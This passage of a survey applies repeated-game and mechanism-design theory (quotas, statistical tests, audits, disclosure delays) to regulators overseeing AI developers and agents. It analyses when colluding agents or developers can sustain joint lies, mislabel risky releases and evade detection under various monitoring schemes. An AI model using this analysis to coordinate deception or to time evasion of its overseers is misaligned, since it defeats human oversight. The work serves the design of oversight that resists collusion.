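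Developers who dislike audits in both states are a harder case, because always claiming low risk already gives them their favourite safeguard in every round. An overseer without money therefore has nothing to offer them, however impatient they are. An overseer with money can offer a developer an audit. Switching from a self-test to an audit lowers the developer's payoff by 2 at low risk and by 1 at high risk, so D = 1. The lie gives the developer 0.5 more per round than the target, and the condition δ × 0.5 < (1−δ) × 1 again gives δ < 2/3.

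### Replacing infinitely many checks with two

If the game has no last round, there are infinitely many deceptions, so an overseer cannot check them one by one. Azacis and Vida reduce the task to two checks. The first is the weaker version of Maskin monotonicity from the previous section, which covers lies that last one round and requires finitely many comparisons.

The second check treats collusion as a repeated game. In each round, every player names a state, objects or quits. If all the players name the same state, each gets the value, in the true state, of the target's outcome for the named state. A lone objector gets the value of the best offer the overseer can make. Quitting is worth zero, and any other combination is ruinous for at least one player. The target passes if its payoffs are the only efficient equilibrium payoffs of this game, so the players can't sustain any collusion better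 than the target. A computer can approximate the set of equilibrium payoffs using Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's 1990 method.

Azacis and Vida illustrate this with two agents and two equally likely states:

| Outcome | State θ | State θ′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 12, 12 (wanted) | 10, 18 |
| b | 18, 10 | 12, 12 (wanted) |
| c | 10, 11 | 11, 10 |

If the agents always claim the opposite state, they average 14 each instead of 12. When the true state is θ′ and they claim θ, agent 1 gets only 10 from outcome a. Suppose the overseer offers agent 1 outcome c now and an average of 13 later. An honest agent turns this down if the discount factor δ is at most 2/3, but a lying agent takes it only if δ is below 1/2. Raising the offered average to 13⅓ lets the overseer break the lie at every δ below 3/5, so the overseer needs to know only that the agents' δ is below 3/5. For the offer of 13, Azacis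 and Vida also calculated that an average of 12 each is the only efficient equilibrium payoff of the associated game at δ = 1/4, while the agents can sustain more at δ = 2/3.

When there are at least three agents with strict preferences, the overseer can use lotteries, and there is no last round, dynamic monotonicity is both necessary and sufficient, and the overseer doesn't need the no-veto-power condition. Azacis and Vida achieve this by ensuring that no agent is ever completely satisfied when reports conflict. Even an agent that wins control of later rounds gets it only with a probability below 1, which rises with the number it names. Some agent would therefore always gain by naming a higher number, so conflicting reports are never an equilibrium.

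The agents' patience does not matter for one important class of targets. Suppose the overseer chooses the level of a public good, such as clean air, and wants to maximise the sum of the agents' payoffs. If each agent's payoff is a smooth, strictly concave function of the level and the best level is never at either extreme, the overseer can secure the target with three or more agents at any discount factor. The target is efficient, and changes in a dissenter's future payoff again serve as a payment against lies that last one round.

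### Agents who leave one at a time

A known last round helps the overseer, but only if it is the last round for everyone. In the overlapping-generations model described earlier, a new agent regularly replaces the oldest, so each agent has a final round but the group does not. Long lives let the overseer secure almost any target if agents' preferences last a lifetime, but help the agents collude if those preferences change every round.

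Suppose three agents choose between outcomes b and c. In each round, each agent is equally likely to prefer either, and gets 2 from its favourite and 1 from the other. The overseer wants b only if all three prefer it. Following this rule gives each agent an average of 13/8 per round. If the agents all claim to prefer b whenever at least two of them do, the majority always gets its way and the average rises to 14/8.

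The oldest colluding agent will soon be replaced, so it has little reason to keep to the plan unless it is rewarded before it leaves. For most of the time between two replacements, the agents tell the lie that benefits everyone. Shortly before the oldest leaves, they switch to a lie that favours it, such as claiming to be unanimous whenever it prefers b. An agent that breaks the plan early loses this reward, because everyone returns to honesty. If the agents live long enough, the collusion is an equilibrium under any regime. More generally, this happens whenever some lie would leave every agent, at every age, better off over the rest of its life. The main exception is a target that depends only on what the oldest agent prefers, since the others may then be unable to provide the reward.

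If the overseer instead replaced all three agents together on a known date, each group would face a finite horizon. The overseer could then break every joint lie, because the target passes Maskin's test. Ordinary staff turnover at a developer or an audit firm is closer to the first case than to this one.

### When nobody knows how patient the agents are

The thresholds so far assume that the agents know one another's discount factors. An overseer might hope that uncertainty about them would make collusion too difficult. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies equilibria in which each player's strategy is optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. David Blackwell introduced this criterion for individual decisions in 1962.

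If the players see all of each other's actions, this requirement changes little. A folk theorem still holds, with one adjustment to the worst punishment the players can impose. Some punishments require the punishers to randomise, which they will do only if they are indifferent between the actions involved. In the standard theory, later rewards can create this indifference, but they have to match the discount factor exactly. A Blackwell equilibrium cannot rely on such rewards, so the punishers must be indifferent within the round.

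Collusion that relies on simple triggers needs no such fine-tuning. The two experts can use the same strategies, lying until someone is honest, at every discount factor above 1/2, so they need to know only that both their discount factors exceed that threshold. Cavounidis and colleagues add that when a player represents a group, such as a firm or a country, all sufficiently patient members will agree on the strategy even if some are more patient than others.

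Uncertainty about patience has more effect when the players see one another's actions poorly. If they see only a noisy public signal and cannot coordinate on a shared random event, then in almost all games they can randomise only where the one-round equilibrium already requires it. If each player sees only a private signal, and the signals are independent given the players' actions, then in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma they can only repeat the one-round equilibrium. Experts in such a game would report honestly, but this result does not cover the two experts in the example, because each learns the other's report from its own assignment.

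### What sets the discount factor

For an agent that an overseer reviews at regular intervals, the discount factor has three ingredients. Let r be the agent's yearly rate of time preference, s the chance that the relationship survives another year, and L the length of a round in years. Then

δ = (s/(1+r))^L.

Suppose a developer discounts the future at 20 per cent a year and there is a 75 per cent chance that it will still face the same regulator and the same rules a year from now. With yearly reviews, δ = 0.75/1.2 = 0.625. With monthly reviews, δ is the twelfth root of 0.625, or about 0.96. δ is higher because the next round comes sooner, not because the developer is more patient.

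Two agents with these discount factors could be in the position of the experts, who can sustain their joint lie under every regime once δ reaches 2/3. With yearly reviews, the overseer can break the lie because an expert that dissents keeps its gain for a year before its partner can respond. With monthly reviews, the partner responds within a month, and the lie holds. The lie holds when reviews are less than about ten months apart.

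A later penalty deters a developer only if the developer is patient enough. Suppose a developer can gain 3 per month by breaking a safety rule until the next review, when it is caught and starts losing 1 per month permanently. It complies if δ × 1 ≥ (1−δ) × 3, or δ ≥ 3/4, where δ is its discount factor over the time until that review.

| Reviews | δ | Can the experts' joint lie survive? | Does the penalty deter? |
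| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 0.625 | No | No |
| Monthly | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |

Patience makes future penalties a stronger deterrent, but it also helps agents sustain collusion. An overseer that wants to deter one developer acting alone should prefer patient agents and frequent reviews. An overseer that relies on several agents to report on a shared state has reason to prefer impatient agents and infrequent reviews, which make collusion harder to sustain.

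The overseer can choose the length of a round, within limits, but has less control over how patient the agent is and how likely the relationship is to continue. A developer that is running out of money, or that expects a decisive lead over its rivals within a year, will discount the future heavily. The chance that the relationship continues depends on the regulator as well as the developer, since an election or a new law can end it. For an AI system, continuation depends on whether the same system will face the overseer again, or whether it cares about what happens to its successors. The overseer can infer the system's time preference only from its choices.

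Announcing a final round helps an overseer against collusion but weakens its penalties. With ten rounds and δ = 0.9, the share of the remaining weight that falls on later rounds drops below 3/4 in round 7. From then on, the developer has too little to lose in later rounds for the penalty in the example to deter it.

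## How independent must the rounds be when each agent's information is private?

The regimes in the last two sections rely on agents who all see the same state, so that one can expose a lie the others tell. But a developer often knows things about its own model that no rival can check. The overseer can still compare the developer's reports over many rounds with what it would expect from honest reports. A developer that reports low risk for every one of its models is probably lying about some of them, even if no single report looks suspicious.

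Jackson and Sonnenschein turned this idea into a general mechanism in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005; published in *Econometrica* in 2007). The overseer links K independent copies of the same decision and fixes how often each agent must report each *type*, the part of the state that only that agent knows. If an agent has a certain type with probability 1/4, it must report that type in exactly a quarter of the K decisions. The overseer then applies its target to each decision as though the reports were true. Economists call this a *quota mechanism*. Unlike the dynamic payment schemes described earlier, it needs no payments, and the loss from private information approaches zero as K grows.

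### Votes that reveal how much the voters care

In Jackson and Sonnenschein's first example, two agents vote between two options, a and b. Each agent is equally likely to favour either option, and equally likely to care strongly or weakly. Getting its preferred option is worth 2 to an agent that cares strongly and 1 to an agent that cares weakly. The overseer wants the option with the higher total value, and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

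In a single round, an agent that cares weakly does better by claiming to care strongly, so the overseer can't learn from the claims how strongly each agent cares. If the overseer has to treat both agents and both options alike, it can do no better than a vote, with a coin toss when the agents disagree.

Now suppose the agents vote on two such questions, and each must claim to care strongly about one and weakly about the other. An agent that cares more about one question has an incentive to say which. If it cares equally about both, it picks one at random. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions (Extended Version)*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) calculated that when the agents disagree on a question and one cares more about it, linking the votes lowers that agent's chance of losing from a half to a quarter. The table gives each agent's chance of getting its way and its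 average payoff per question.

| | Cares strongly | Cares weakly | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1.125 |
| Two linked votes | 13/16 | 11/16 | 1.156 |
| Target | 7/8 | 5/8 | 1.188 |

Linking two questions closes half the gap to the target. Linking more closes more of it, but *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, a working paper on such votes, proves that no finite number closes it completely.

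Linking can also help where payments alone fail. Suppose a seller values an object at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer values it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with all values equally likely. A theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) implies that no mechanism can make them trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, if both are free to walk away. With many objects, the overseer can require each side to report each of its five possible values for a fifth of the objects, and let them trade an object at the midpoint of the two reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. Nearly all the right trades then take place.

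A seller who happens to value all 500 objects at 0.7 or more would lose by taking part. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let either side cancel the whole set of trades at the end. Neither side can cancel individual trades, because in some settings an agent could lie about selected objects and then withdraw from selected trades.

### Why honesty pays under a quota

The theorem assumes that types are independent across agents and across decisions, and that the overseer knows how likely each type is. Each agent's payoff depends only on its own type and the outcome, and payoffs add up across decisions. The target must be *ex ante efficient*, which means that no other rule would raise one agent's expected payoff, calculated before the agents learn their types, without lowering another's.

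Under these assumptions, there is an equilibrium in which the agents are nearly always honest, and the chance of a wrong outcome in any given decision goes to zero as K grows. The agents' average payoffs approach those of the target in every equilibrium. The most that any member of a coalition can gain from a joint deviation also goes to zero.

An agent under a quota sometimes has to lie, because its true types rarely match the quota exactly. By the law of large numbers, these forced lies make up a shrinking share of its reports, in proportion to 1/√K. If the target is efficient, the agent has no reason to lie further by swapping reports between decisions, for example by claiming to care strongly where it cares weakly and vice versa. A swap leaves the frequency of each report unchanged, so the other agents expect the same payoffs as before. If the swap benefited the agent, the overseer could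 have built it into the target and made this agent better off without making the others worse off, so the target would not have been efficient.

The argument that every equilibrium gives agents about their target payoffs resembles the one for Lee and Sabourian's exits, which always let an agent leave with its target payoff. With quotas, an agent can get close to that payoff by being as honest as its quota allows. The others' reports must also meet their quotas and are independent of the agent's true types, so the agent faces about the same mix of reports as it would if everyone were honest. In every equilibrium, therefore, no agent gets much less than its target payoff, and because the target is efficient, no agent can get much more.

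With three or more agents, the quotas alone do not guarantee this payoff. Suppose three agents decide many questions by majority vote, and each must vote yes on half of them. If the votes are independent, agent 1 gets its way on three quarters of the questions. If agents 2 and 3 always vote alike, agent 1 gets its way on only half, even though every agent meets its quota. Jackson and Sonnenschein's overseer therefore checks whether the agents' reports look independent of one another. If a group's reports look correlated, the overseer replaces them with random ones.

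Honesty is still a best response only on average, as in Athey and Segal's mechanism. In the two linked votes, suppose agent 1 favours a on both questions, strongly on the first and weakly on the second. If it knew that agent 2 also favoured a on the first question but would claim strong support for b on the second, it would use its own strong claim on the second question to force a coin toss there. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) cites a proof by Hortala-Vallve that, for choices between two options with finitely many copies, no linking mechanism can make honesty best for agents who know one another's types, except for trivial targets.

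Jackson and Sonnenschein also wrongly claimed in the original paper that, in equilibrium, agents tell as few lies as the quota permits. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, showed that agents may tell more when there are three or more types. Suppose a developer has to label one release low-risk, one medium and one high, but its releases are actually low, low and medium. It could meet the quota with one lie, by labelling a low-risk release high. If that lie reduces its payoff by 10, while labelling a low-risk release medium reduces it by 2 and labelling a medium-risk release high reduces it by 3, the developer will prefer to tell the two smaller lies.

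Such chains of lies are limited in length. With m types, an agent tells at most m − 1 times as many lies as the quota requires, because in a longer chain it would be swapping reports among its own true types, which does not benefit it. The share of lies still goes to zero, so the theorem holds with the looser bound.

### A quota of high-risk labels

Consider a developer with n releases, each of which is high-risk with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The regulator sends releases labelled high to an audit and releases labelled low to a self-test, and it requires the developer to label exactly half of them high. Let X be the number of releases that really are high-risk. If the developer is as honest as it can be, it has to mislabel |X − n/2| of them. The expected number is

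E|X − n/2| = (n/2) × C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the releases.

| Releases | Expected wrong labels | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.23 | 12.3% |
| 100 | 3.98 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 1.3% |

As the number of releases n grows, the share of wrong labels falls, but their number keeps rising, roughly as 0.4√n. On average, half of the wrong labels send a high-risk model to a self-test, which happens about twice in 100 releases. An error rate that falls towards zero is good enough for a vote or a sale, but a regulator that fears even a single disaster also has to consider the number of errors.

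The expected numbers are the same if the developer must label each release as it comes, but the errors collect at the end. Once the developer has used up one label, it has to put the other on every remaining release. The last label never carries any information, because the earlier ones determine it.

So far the developer has been as honest as possible, but whether it wants to be depends on its payoffs. A quota fixes how often the developer uses each label but not on which releases, so the developer will put the low labels where it gains the most from a self-test instead of an audit. In the first example of developers who dislike audits, a self-test was worth 4 at low risk and 3 at high risk, while an audit was always worth 2. The developer therefore gains 2 from a low label on a low-risk release and 1 on a high-risk one, so honest labelling is in its interest.

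In the second example, a self-test was always worth 4, while an audit was worth 3 at low risk and 1 at high risk. A low label therefore gains the developer 1 on a low-risk release and 3 on a high-risk one. The developer will reverse the labels wherever it can, mislabeling n − |X − n/2| releases, an average of 8.77 out of 10 and 96.02 out of 100. The regulator would do better assigning labels by coin toss, and the quota performs worse as the number of releases grows.

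A payment for audits also worked in the first case and failed in the second. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, as the number of decisions grows, quotas can approximate a target if and only if payments could implement it in a single round. The condition for both is *cyclical monotonicity*. With one agent, it means that no permutation of the target's outcomes among the agent's types raises the sum of the types' payoffs. In the first example, the right safeguards give 4 + 2 = 6 and the reversed ones 2 + 3 = 5, so the target meets the condition. In the second, the right safeguards give 4 + 1 = 5 and the reversed ones 3 + 4 = 7, so it does not. Linking mechanisms that also use payments cannot approximate any further targets.

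Cyclical monotonicity is weaker than efficiency, and the difference matters to a safety regulator. The target in the first example is not efficient for the developer, so no regime in Lee and Sabourian's setting could secure it from patient developers. The quota approximately secures it by preventing the developer from claiming that every release is low-risk. The two results are consistent because Lee and Sabourian's overseer wants the right outcome after every possible history, including a run of a hundred low-risk models, and a quota gives the wrong outcome after such a run.

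The developer also has to be patient. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that their mechanism works over time if the overseer links enough rounds and the agents' discount factor is then close enough to 1. An impatient developer would rather use its low labels early. If a low label saves it 2 on a low-risk release and 1 on a high-risk one, saving a label for a low-risk release stops being worthwhile when the wait reaches about seven rounds at δ = 0.9, or about 69 rounds at δ = 0.99. With δ = 0.9 and 50 low labels for 100 releases, the developer does best by labeling the first 47 releases low whatever their risk and saving only the last three labels for low-risk releases. It then mislabels about 47 releases, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the labels. Applying the quota to shorter blocks, such as five low labels in every ten releases, would shorten the wait but bring back the larger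 sampling error.

### What happens when the quota is wrong

Ball and Kattwinkel were the first to work out how quotas perform when the number of decisions is finite and the overseer may be wrong about the distribution. Their motivating example is a doctor who tends to overprescribe painkillers. Regulators in the United States use monitoring programmes to find doctors who prescribe opioids to an unusually large share of their patients. This monitoring works somewhat like a quota because it forces the doctor to choose which patients get the drug, but most of the doctor's patients may need it.

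For one agent with m types and K decisions, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

(m − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K).

With several agents, their bounds add up. For a doctor with 100 patients who either need the drug or do not, the formula gives at most five patients with the wrong medication. If each patient needs the drug with probability one half, the exact figure is 3.98, as in the developer's case, which is close to the bound. With three types of patient and 200 patients, the bound rises to 10 per cent. Finer distinctions require many more decisions, about eight times as many for the same accuracy when m − 1 doubles.

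Making more decisions does not remove the errors caused by a quota based on the wrong distribution. Let q be the share of releases that the regulator requires the developer to label high, and π the true probability of high risk. With two types, a share |π − q| of the labels remains wrong, however many releases there are. With m types, the share is at most m − 1 times the distance between the two distributions. Ball and Kattwinkel calculate that if a quota underestimates patients' need for medication by 1 percentage point, fewer than 2 per cent of patients get the wrong prescription. If the regulator believes that half of all releases are high-risk but the true figure is 70 per cent, a fifth of the labels will be wrong, all of them low labels on high-risk releases.

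Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no sequence of linking mechanisms without payments can approximate the target for a whole range of distributions, unless the target always gives the agent one of its favourite outcomes. For example, if the regulator allows for its uncertainty by accepting any share of high labels between 40 and 70 per cent, the developer will always choose 40. If the regulator first asks the developer to label some releases without any consequences, and sets the quota from the answers, the developer will understate the risk to get a more convenient quota.

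A price avoids this weakness because the regulator does not have to know how common each level of risk is, although it does have to know roughly what an audit costs the developer at each level. The payment of 1.5 per audit in the first example works whether risk is high in 10 per cent of rounds or 90 per cent.

Quotas do protect the overseer against other kinds of ignorance, such as not knowing what the agents believe about each other. Suppose two committee members vote left, centre or right on many issues, and the overseer picks the centre if they vote for opposite sides. A member who wants the centre but expects the other to vote right will vote left to offset it. If each member has to cast a third of its votes for each option, voting left to offset the other no longer helps, because the other member cannot vote right more than a third of the time, whatever it prefers.

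The overseer may also be unsure of the agent's preferences. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, Frankel showed in 2014 that quota-like mechanisms give the best worst-case guarantee if the overseer and the agent both prefer higher actions in higher states. The developer that reverses its labels violates this condition. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a decision-maker that relies on information from a sender with its own aims. The decision-maker commits to taking each action a fixed share of the time, then uses the information as well as that commitment allows. Such quota rules remain optimal when the decision-maker is unsure of both the sender's preferences and the information the sender can provide.

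### When one round's risk predicts the next

When rounds are independent, the realised frequencies quickly approach their long-run values. Suppose instead that each release has the same risk level as the previous one with probability 0.9. This is a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends on the past only through the current one. Half of all releases are still high-risk in the long run, but long streaks of either level are common. Among 100 releases, a quota of one half forces about 12 wrong labels instead of 4. The regulator would need about nine times as many releases to reach the same accuracy as with independent risks.

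A quota also doesn't restrict the order of the reports, which carries information when states persist. An honest developer would change its label about ten times in 100 releases. A developer that chose each label by coin toss would change it about 50 times, though it might still use each label equally often.

Escobar and Toikka (2013) therefore replaced the fixed quota with statistical tests. As Ball and Kattwinkel describe it, their mechanism rejects any history of reports that would be unlikely if the agents were honest. When agents are patient, it can come close to any efficient combination of payoffs that gives each agent enough to take part. The proof bounds the payoffs without determining how the agents behave, so it shows little about which decisions result. This is enough for an overseer that wants to serve the agents, but a regulator may need to know whether the dangerous models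 were audited.

Renou and Tomala (2015) use a similar mechanism and do obtain a result about decisions. They show that the mechanism approximates the target in every communication equilibrium, a broad class of equilibria in which agents may also coordinate through a mediator. Their condition on the target, *undetectable efficiency*, is stricter than cyclical monotonicity and concerns lies that leave no statistical trace. Reversing every label is one such lie in the example, because the reversed sequence has as many high labels and as many changes as the true one.

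Any test must allow for chance. If each release independently has a one-half chance of being high-risk, the number of high-risk releases in 100 usually lies between 40 and 60, so a test that accepts this range lets the developer label 60 releases low instead of 50. For 10,000 releases, a test with the same rate of false alarms accepts 4,900 to 5,100, and the developer can gain only one percentage point. A range can work here because the uncertainty due to chance shrinks as a share of releases when there are more rounds. It failed when the regulator did not know the distribution because more rounds do not reduce that uncertainty.

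The tests also rely on patient agents. Guo and Hörner (2018) studied the repeated allocation of a single good to an agent whose value for it switches between high and low according to a Markov chain. They found the best mechanism for a fixed discount factor. A simple quota is optimal only if the agent is extremely patient.

So the rounds do not have to be independent, but the overseer must know precisely how they depend on each other. This is difficult with AI models, because developers generally intend each generation to be more capable than the last, and its risks may change with its capabilities. Suppose the chance of high risk starts at 50 per cent and rises steadily to 90 per cent over 100 releases, while the regulator keeps its quota at one half. About 70 releases will be high-risk, and 20 of them must carry a low label. If the developer labels honestly as it goes, it runs out of high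 labels around release 77. High risk is most likely in the 23 releases that remain, and about 20 of them will be high-risk models that get only a self-test.

If the regulator knew the trend, it could raise the quota at the right pace. But if it has to infer the trend from the developer's own labels, the developer has reason to make the rise look slower than it is. A statistical test that doesn't account for the trend may also reject the reports of an honest developer whose models have become riskier. The regulator needs evidence that the developer cannot influence, such as incident records or outside evaluations, or it has to use payments that do not depend on how common high risk is. These payments also fail if the drift changes what an audit costs the developer at each level of risk.

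### How one member of a group ends up in charge

Quotas treat all rounds in a block alike, apart from the reports agents have already used up. An overseer can instead adjust each agent's future influence after every report. Carrasco and Fuchs's scheme for joint decisions without payments works this way and ends in dictatorship.

In their model, every member's favourite action in a round is a number between 0 and 1. Ideally, the group would choose a compromise, such as the average. But suppose one of two members wants 0.7 and expects the other to report 0.5. If it reports 0.7, the average is 0.6, but if it reports 0.9, the average is the 0.7 it wants.

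The group can discourage such exaggeration by giving a member that reports an extreme preference more weight in the current decision but less in later ones, while a member that reports a moderate preference gains weight in later decisions. This is better than ignoring extreme reports, because it gives each member more say when it cares most. It also resembles Casella's *storable votes*, which let people save a vote on one issue for a later one, except that Carrasco and Fuchs's members can also borrow influence from later decisions.

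The members' weights therefore have to keep changing, with no tendency to return to equality. Each weight is a *martingale*, which means that its expected value in the next round equals its present value, under probabilities that Carrasco and Fuchs adjust for the members' incentives to lie. By a theorem in probability, such a process must eventually settle. While two members still share power, their weights have to respond to their reports to keep the members honest, so the weights can settle only once a single member decides everything. That member then has no reason to lie, and the others' reports no longer matter.

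Similarly, if two gamblers start with ten chips each and bet one chip on each toss of a fair coin, one of them will be broke after 100 tosses on average. If they start with a hundred chips each, this takes 10,000 tosses on average. When members are patient, small changes in future influence are enough to keep them honest, so patience works like a larger stock of chips. Very patient members therefore come close to the ideal compromise in the rounds that matter most to them.

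Carrasco and Fuchs compare this with Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas, which also approach efficiency when agents are patient. Quotas instead lose some efficiency because agents may run out of the reports they need near the end. An agent can then be even worse off in the final rounds than under a dictatorship, although a new block of rounds could begin with fresh quotas. In Carrasco and Fuchs's scheme, the losing member never regains its influence. They suggest that the right to leave the group would limit how far one member can dominate, as it might in a monetary union, but their model does not include this right.

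## How much of the past must be seen, and by whom?

The statistical tests in the previous section work because the overseer keeps a record of every report. If the overseer also publishes that record, agents can check whether their partners have kept to a joint lie. How much the overseer sees of the agents therefore matters separately from how much the agents see of one another.

Punishment deters more effectively when violations are easier to detect. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 a month deterred a developer from a violation worth 3 a month if its discount factor was at least 3/4. If each review catches the violation only with probability q, the threshold rises to 3/(3+q), or 0.92 at q = 0.25. Colluding agents must also catch anyone who breaks their rule, so better information about each other helps them collude. The overseer therefore wants to see the agents' conduct clearly while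 limiting what each agent sees of the others' reports.

### The chance that a partner notices

The example of two experts with one worthwhile task shows how much colluders need to see. Each expert earns 1 per round if both lie and 0 if both are honest, and an expert that is honest while its partner lies earns 2. In the original mechanism, each expert learns its partner's report from the task it is assigned. Suppose instead that the experts only write the reports, while their firms send other staff to do the work and settle the wages and costs much later. The payoffs stay the same, but when one expert is honest, its partner now finds out with only probability q in each round, and an expert that lied is never mistaken for an honest one.

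The experts agree to lie until one of them notices a departure, and to be honest from then on. Let V be the total value to an expert of abandoning the lie and staying honest. It earns 2 now, and with probability 1−q it goes unnoticed and faces the same situation in the next round. Once its partner notices, it earns 0. Therefore

V = 2 + δ(1−q)V, which gives V = 2/(1 − δ(1−q)).

Lying forever is worth 1/(1−δ). This is at least V when

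δ ≥ 1/(1+q).

The threshold discount factor is the usual 1/2 at q = 1 and rises to 0.8 at q = 0.25. At q = 0, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The same is true for an agent that remembers nothing from earlier rounds, even if the overseer publishes everything.

An overseer can keep reports confidential to lower q. The joint lie survives whenever q is at least (1−δ)/δ, so the more patient the agents are, the lower q must be to break it. The overseer could instead publish every report after a delay. If a departure from the lie stays hidden for n rounds, an expert that turns honest earns 2 in each of those rounds and 0 afterwards, for a discounted average of 2(1−δⁿ). The lie then survives if δⁿ is at least 1/2.

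| Discount factor | Chance of noticing above which the lie survives | Rounds of delay needed to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 67% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 |

Partial secrecy is enough to stop impatient agents from colluding, but very patient ones can collude even if they detect only one in a hundred departures from their agreement. The delay in disclosure has to be long enough that agents value a payoff after the delay at half of what it would be worth now. For the developer whose yearly discount factor was 0.625, that delay is about 18 months, whether it reports monthly or weekly.

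Confidentiality also fails if the agents can prove to one another what they reported. An expert could demand to see its partner's copy of the report after every round, and treat a refusal as a departure. The overseer should therefore not issue receipts that an agent can show to others, just as voters in a secret ballot get no proof of how they voted.

### False alarms and missing names

Colluders usually have to rely on rumours or published statistics, which can mislead them. Suppose both experts see the same public alarm, which sounds with probability f = 0.05 when both lie and q = 0.25 when one is honest. They cannot tell who caused it, so the only punishment is for both to return to honesty.

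Let L be what an alarm costs each expert in lost future gains. Being honest for one round earns an expert an extra 1 but raises the chance of an alarm by q−f. Deterrence therefore requires (q−f)L to be at least 1, so L must be at least 5. But false alarms also trigger the punishment, at an average cost of fL, or at least 0.25 per round. The experts can therefore average at most

1 − f/(q−f) = 0.75,

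however patient they are. If they end the collusion at the first alarm, it works when δ is at least 1/(1+q−2f), about 0.87. More patient experts can toss a public coin and ignore some of the alarms, but this does not raise the limit of 0.75. If a departure no more than doubles the chance of an alarm, collusion is not worth having at all.

If the alarm names the culprit, the experts need not give up any joint value. Suppose it names each expert with probability 0.25 when that expert is honest and 0.05 when it lies, whatever the other does, and the named expert pays the other 5. Honesty then raises an expert's expected payment by 0.2 × 5 = 1, which cancels the gain from honesty. When both lie, each pays and receives 0.25 per round on average, so both keep the full value of the joint lie. They will pay if δ is at least 5/6, because refusing saves 5 but ends a collusion worth 1 in every later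 round. Without money, they could instead make later rounds less favourable to the named expert and more favourable to the other.

An alarm without names cannot support such transfers. A payment from expert 1 to expert 2 after every alarm would discourage expert 1 from being honest, but would encourage expert 2 to set off alarms.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) proves that patient agents can sustain the usual range of payoffs even though they see only a noisy public signal. The main condition, pairwise full rank, is that there are combinations of actions from which, for any two agents, no deviation by one produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other. The theorem also needs each agent's own actions to be statistically distinguishable, which *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a short summary, calls individual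 full rank. The signals do not have to be accurate, because patient agents can respond to many weak signals with small changes in future payoffs.

An overseer that has to publish something about the agents' reports should therefore leave out the names. This does not stop collusion if the remaining information is exact, because colluders can threaten to punish everyone without a false alarm ever triggering the punishment. Removing names works best when honest mistakes or other noise cause some false alarms.

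### When each agent sees something different

Private signals create another problem for colluders. An expert that notices something suspicious may not know whether its partner has noticed it too. If it starts punishing alone, the partner may mistake the punishment for a new deviation. An expert may also prefer to ignore an alarm if it believes its partner is still telling the joint lie.

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proves a folk theorem for two players who see only private signals. The theorem holds for almost all such games if each player can receive enough different signals. The players do not need to talk or share a public coin toss. So an overseer cannot count on preventing patient agents from colluding just by giving each of them different information.

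The negative result of Cavounidis and colleagues for independent private signals is compatible with Sugaya's theorem because it covers only strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. In Sugaya's theorem, players can choose strategies to suit a known discount factor. Private signals are therefore a greater obstacle to agents who do not know how patient their partners are than to those who do.

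Talking can help agents combine what they have seen separately. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) studies how communication changes what players with private signals can achieve. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) shows that if agents can exchange free, unverifiable messages, individual full rank is enough for patient agents to sustain payoffs better than those of a one-round equilibrium. This result applies to the two experts' joint lie if their signals meet that condition.

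Conversation between agents cannot replace signals about what they did. If the overseer keeps reports completely secret, an expert that was honest can claim to have lied as agreed, and its partner has no evidence against it. But if each agent learns a little about the others, banning them from publishing what they learn gives weak protection against collusion when they can still meet.

### More frequent rounds, and more frequent news

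The earlier finding that shorter rounds help the experts collude was based on the assumption that they see every departure. When they see only noisy traces of departures, shorter rounds can make collusion harder.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that have the same effect when monitoring is perfect: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between actions and faster reporting of information. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps partners cooperate, but the other two changes eventually make cooperation harder. Shorter periods each provide less information, and faster reporting prevents partners from judging a long stretch of conduct as a whole.

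Suppose the experts' reports are secret, but members of the public complain when nobody does the worthwhile task. Complaints arrive on average twice a year while both experts lie, but only once every two years if one is honest. Complaints therefore reassure the colluders that both are still lying, while a period without any suggests that one has been honest. The overseer publishes the complaints but does not use them, and the experts can punish a departure from collusion only by both returning to honesty. Payoffs are now per year, so the joint lie is worth 1 a year to each expert.

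If the experts report once a year, the chance of no complaint is 0.135 when both lie and 0.607 when one is honest. By the formula for alarms without names, patient experts can average up to 1 − 0.135/(0.607 − 0.135), or about 0.71 a year. If they report monthly and see the complaints monthly, the chance of a month without a complaint is 0.847 when both lie and 0.959 when one is honest. Such a month sets off the alarm, and one expert's honesty makes it only slightly more likely. The experts would therefore lose more than seven times as much from false alarms as they gain from lying, so lying isn't worthwhile however patient they are.

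Now suppose the experts still report monthly, but the overseer publishes the complaints only at the end of the year. The experts can punish honesty by agreeing to stop lying after a year without complaints. One honest month raises the chance of such a year only from 0.135 to 0.153, so to deter it, the punishment has to take away about 4.6 years' payoff from the joint lie. But the same punishment deters honesty in all 12 months, and false alarms trigger it in only 13.5 per cent of years. Sufficiently patient experts can now average about 0.37 a year, compared with nothing under monthly publication.

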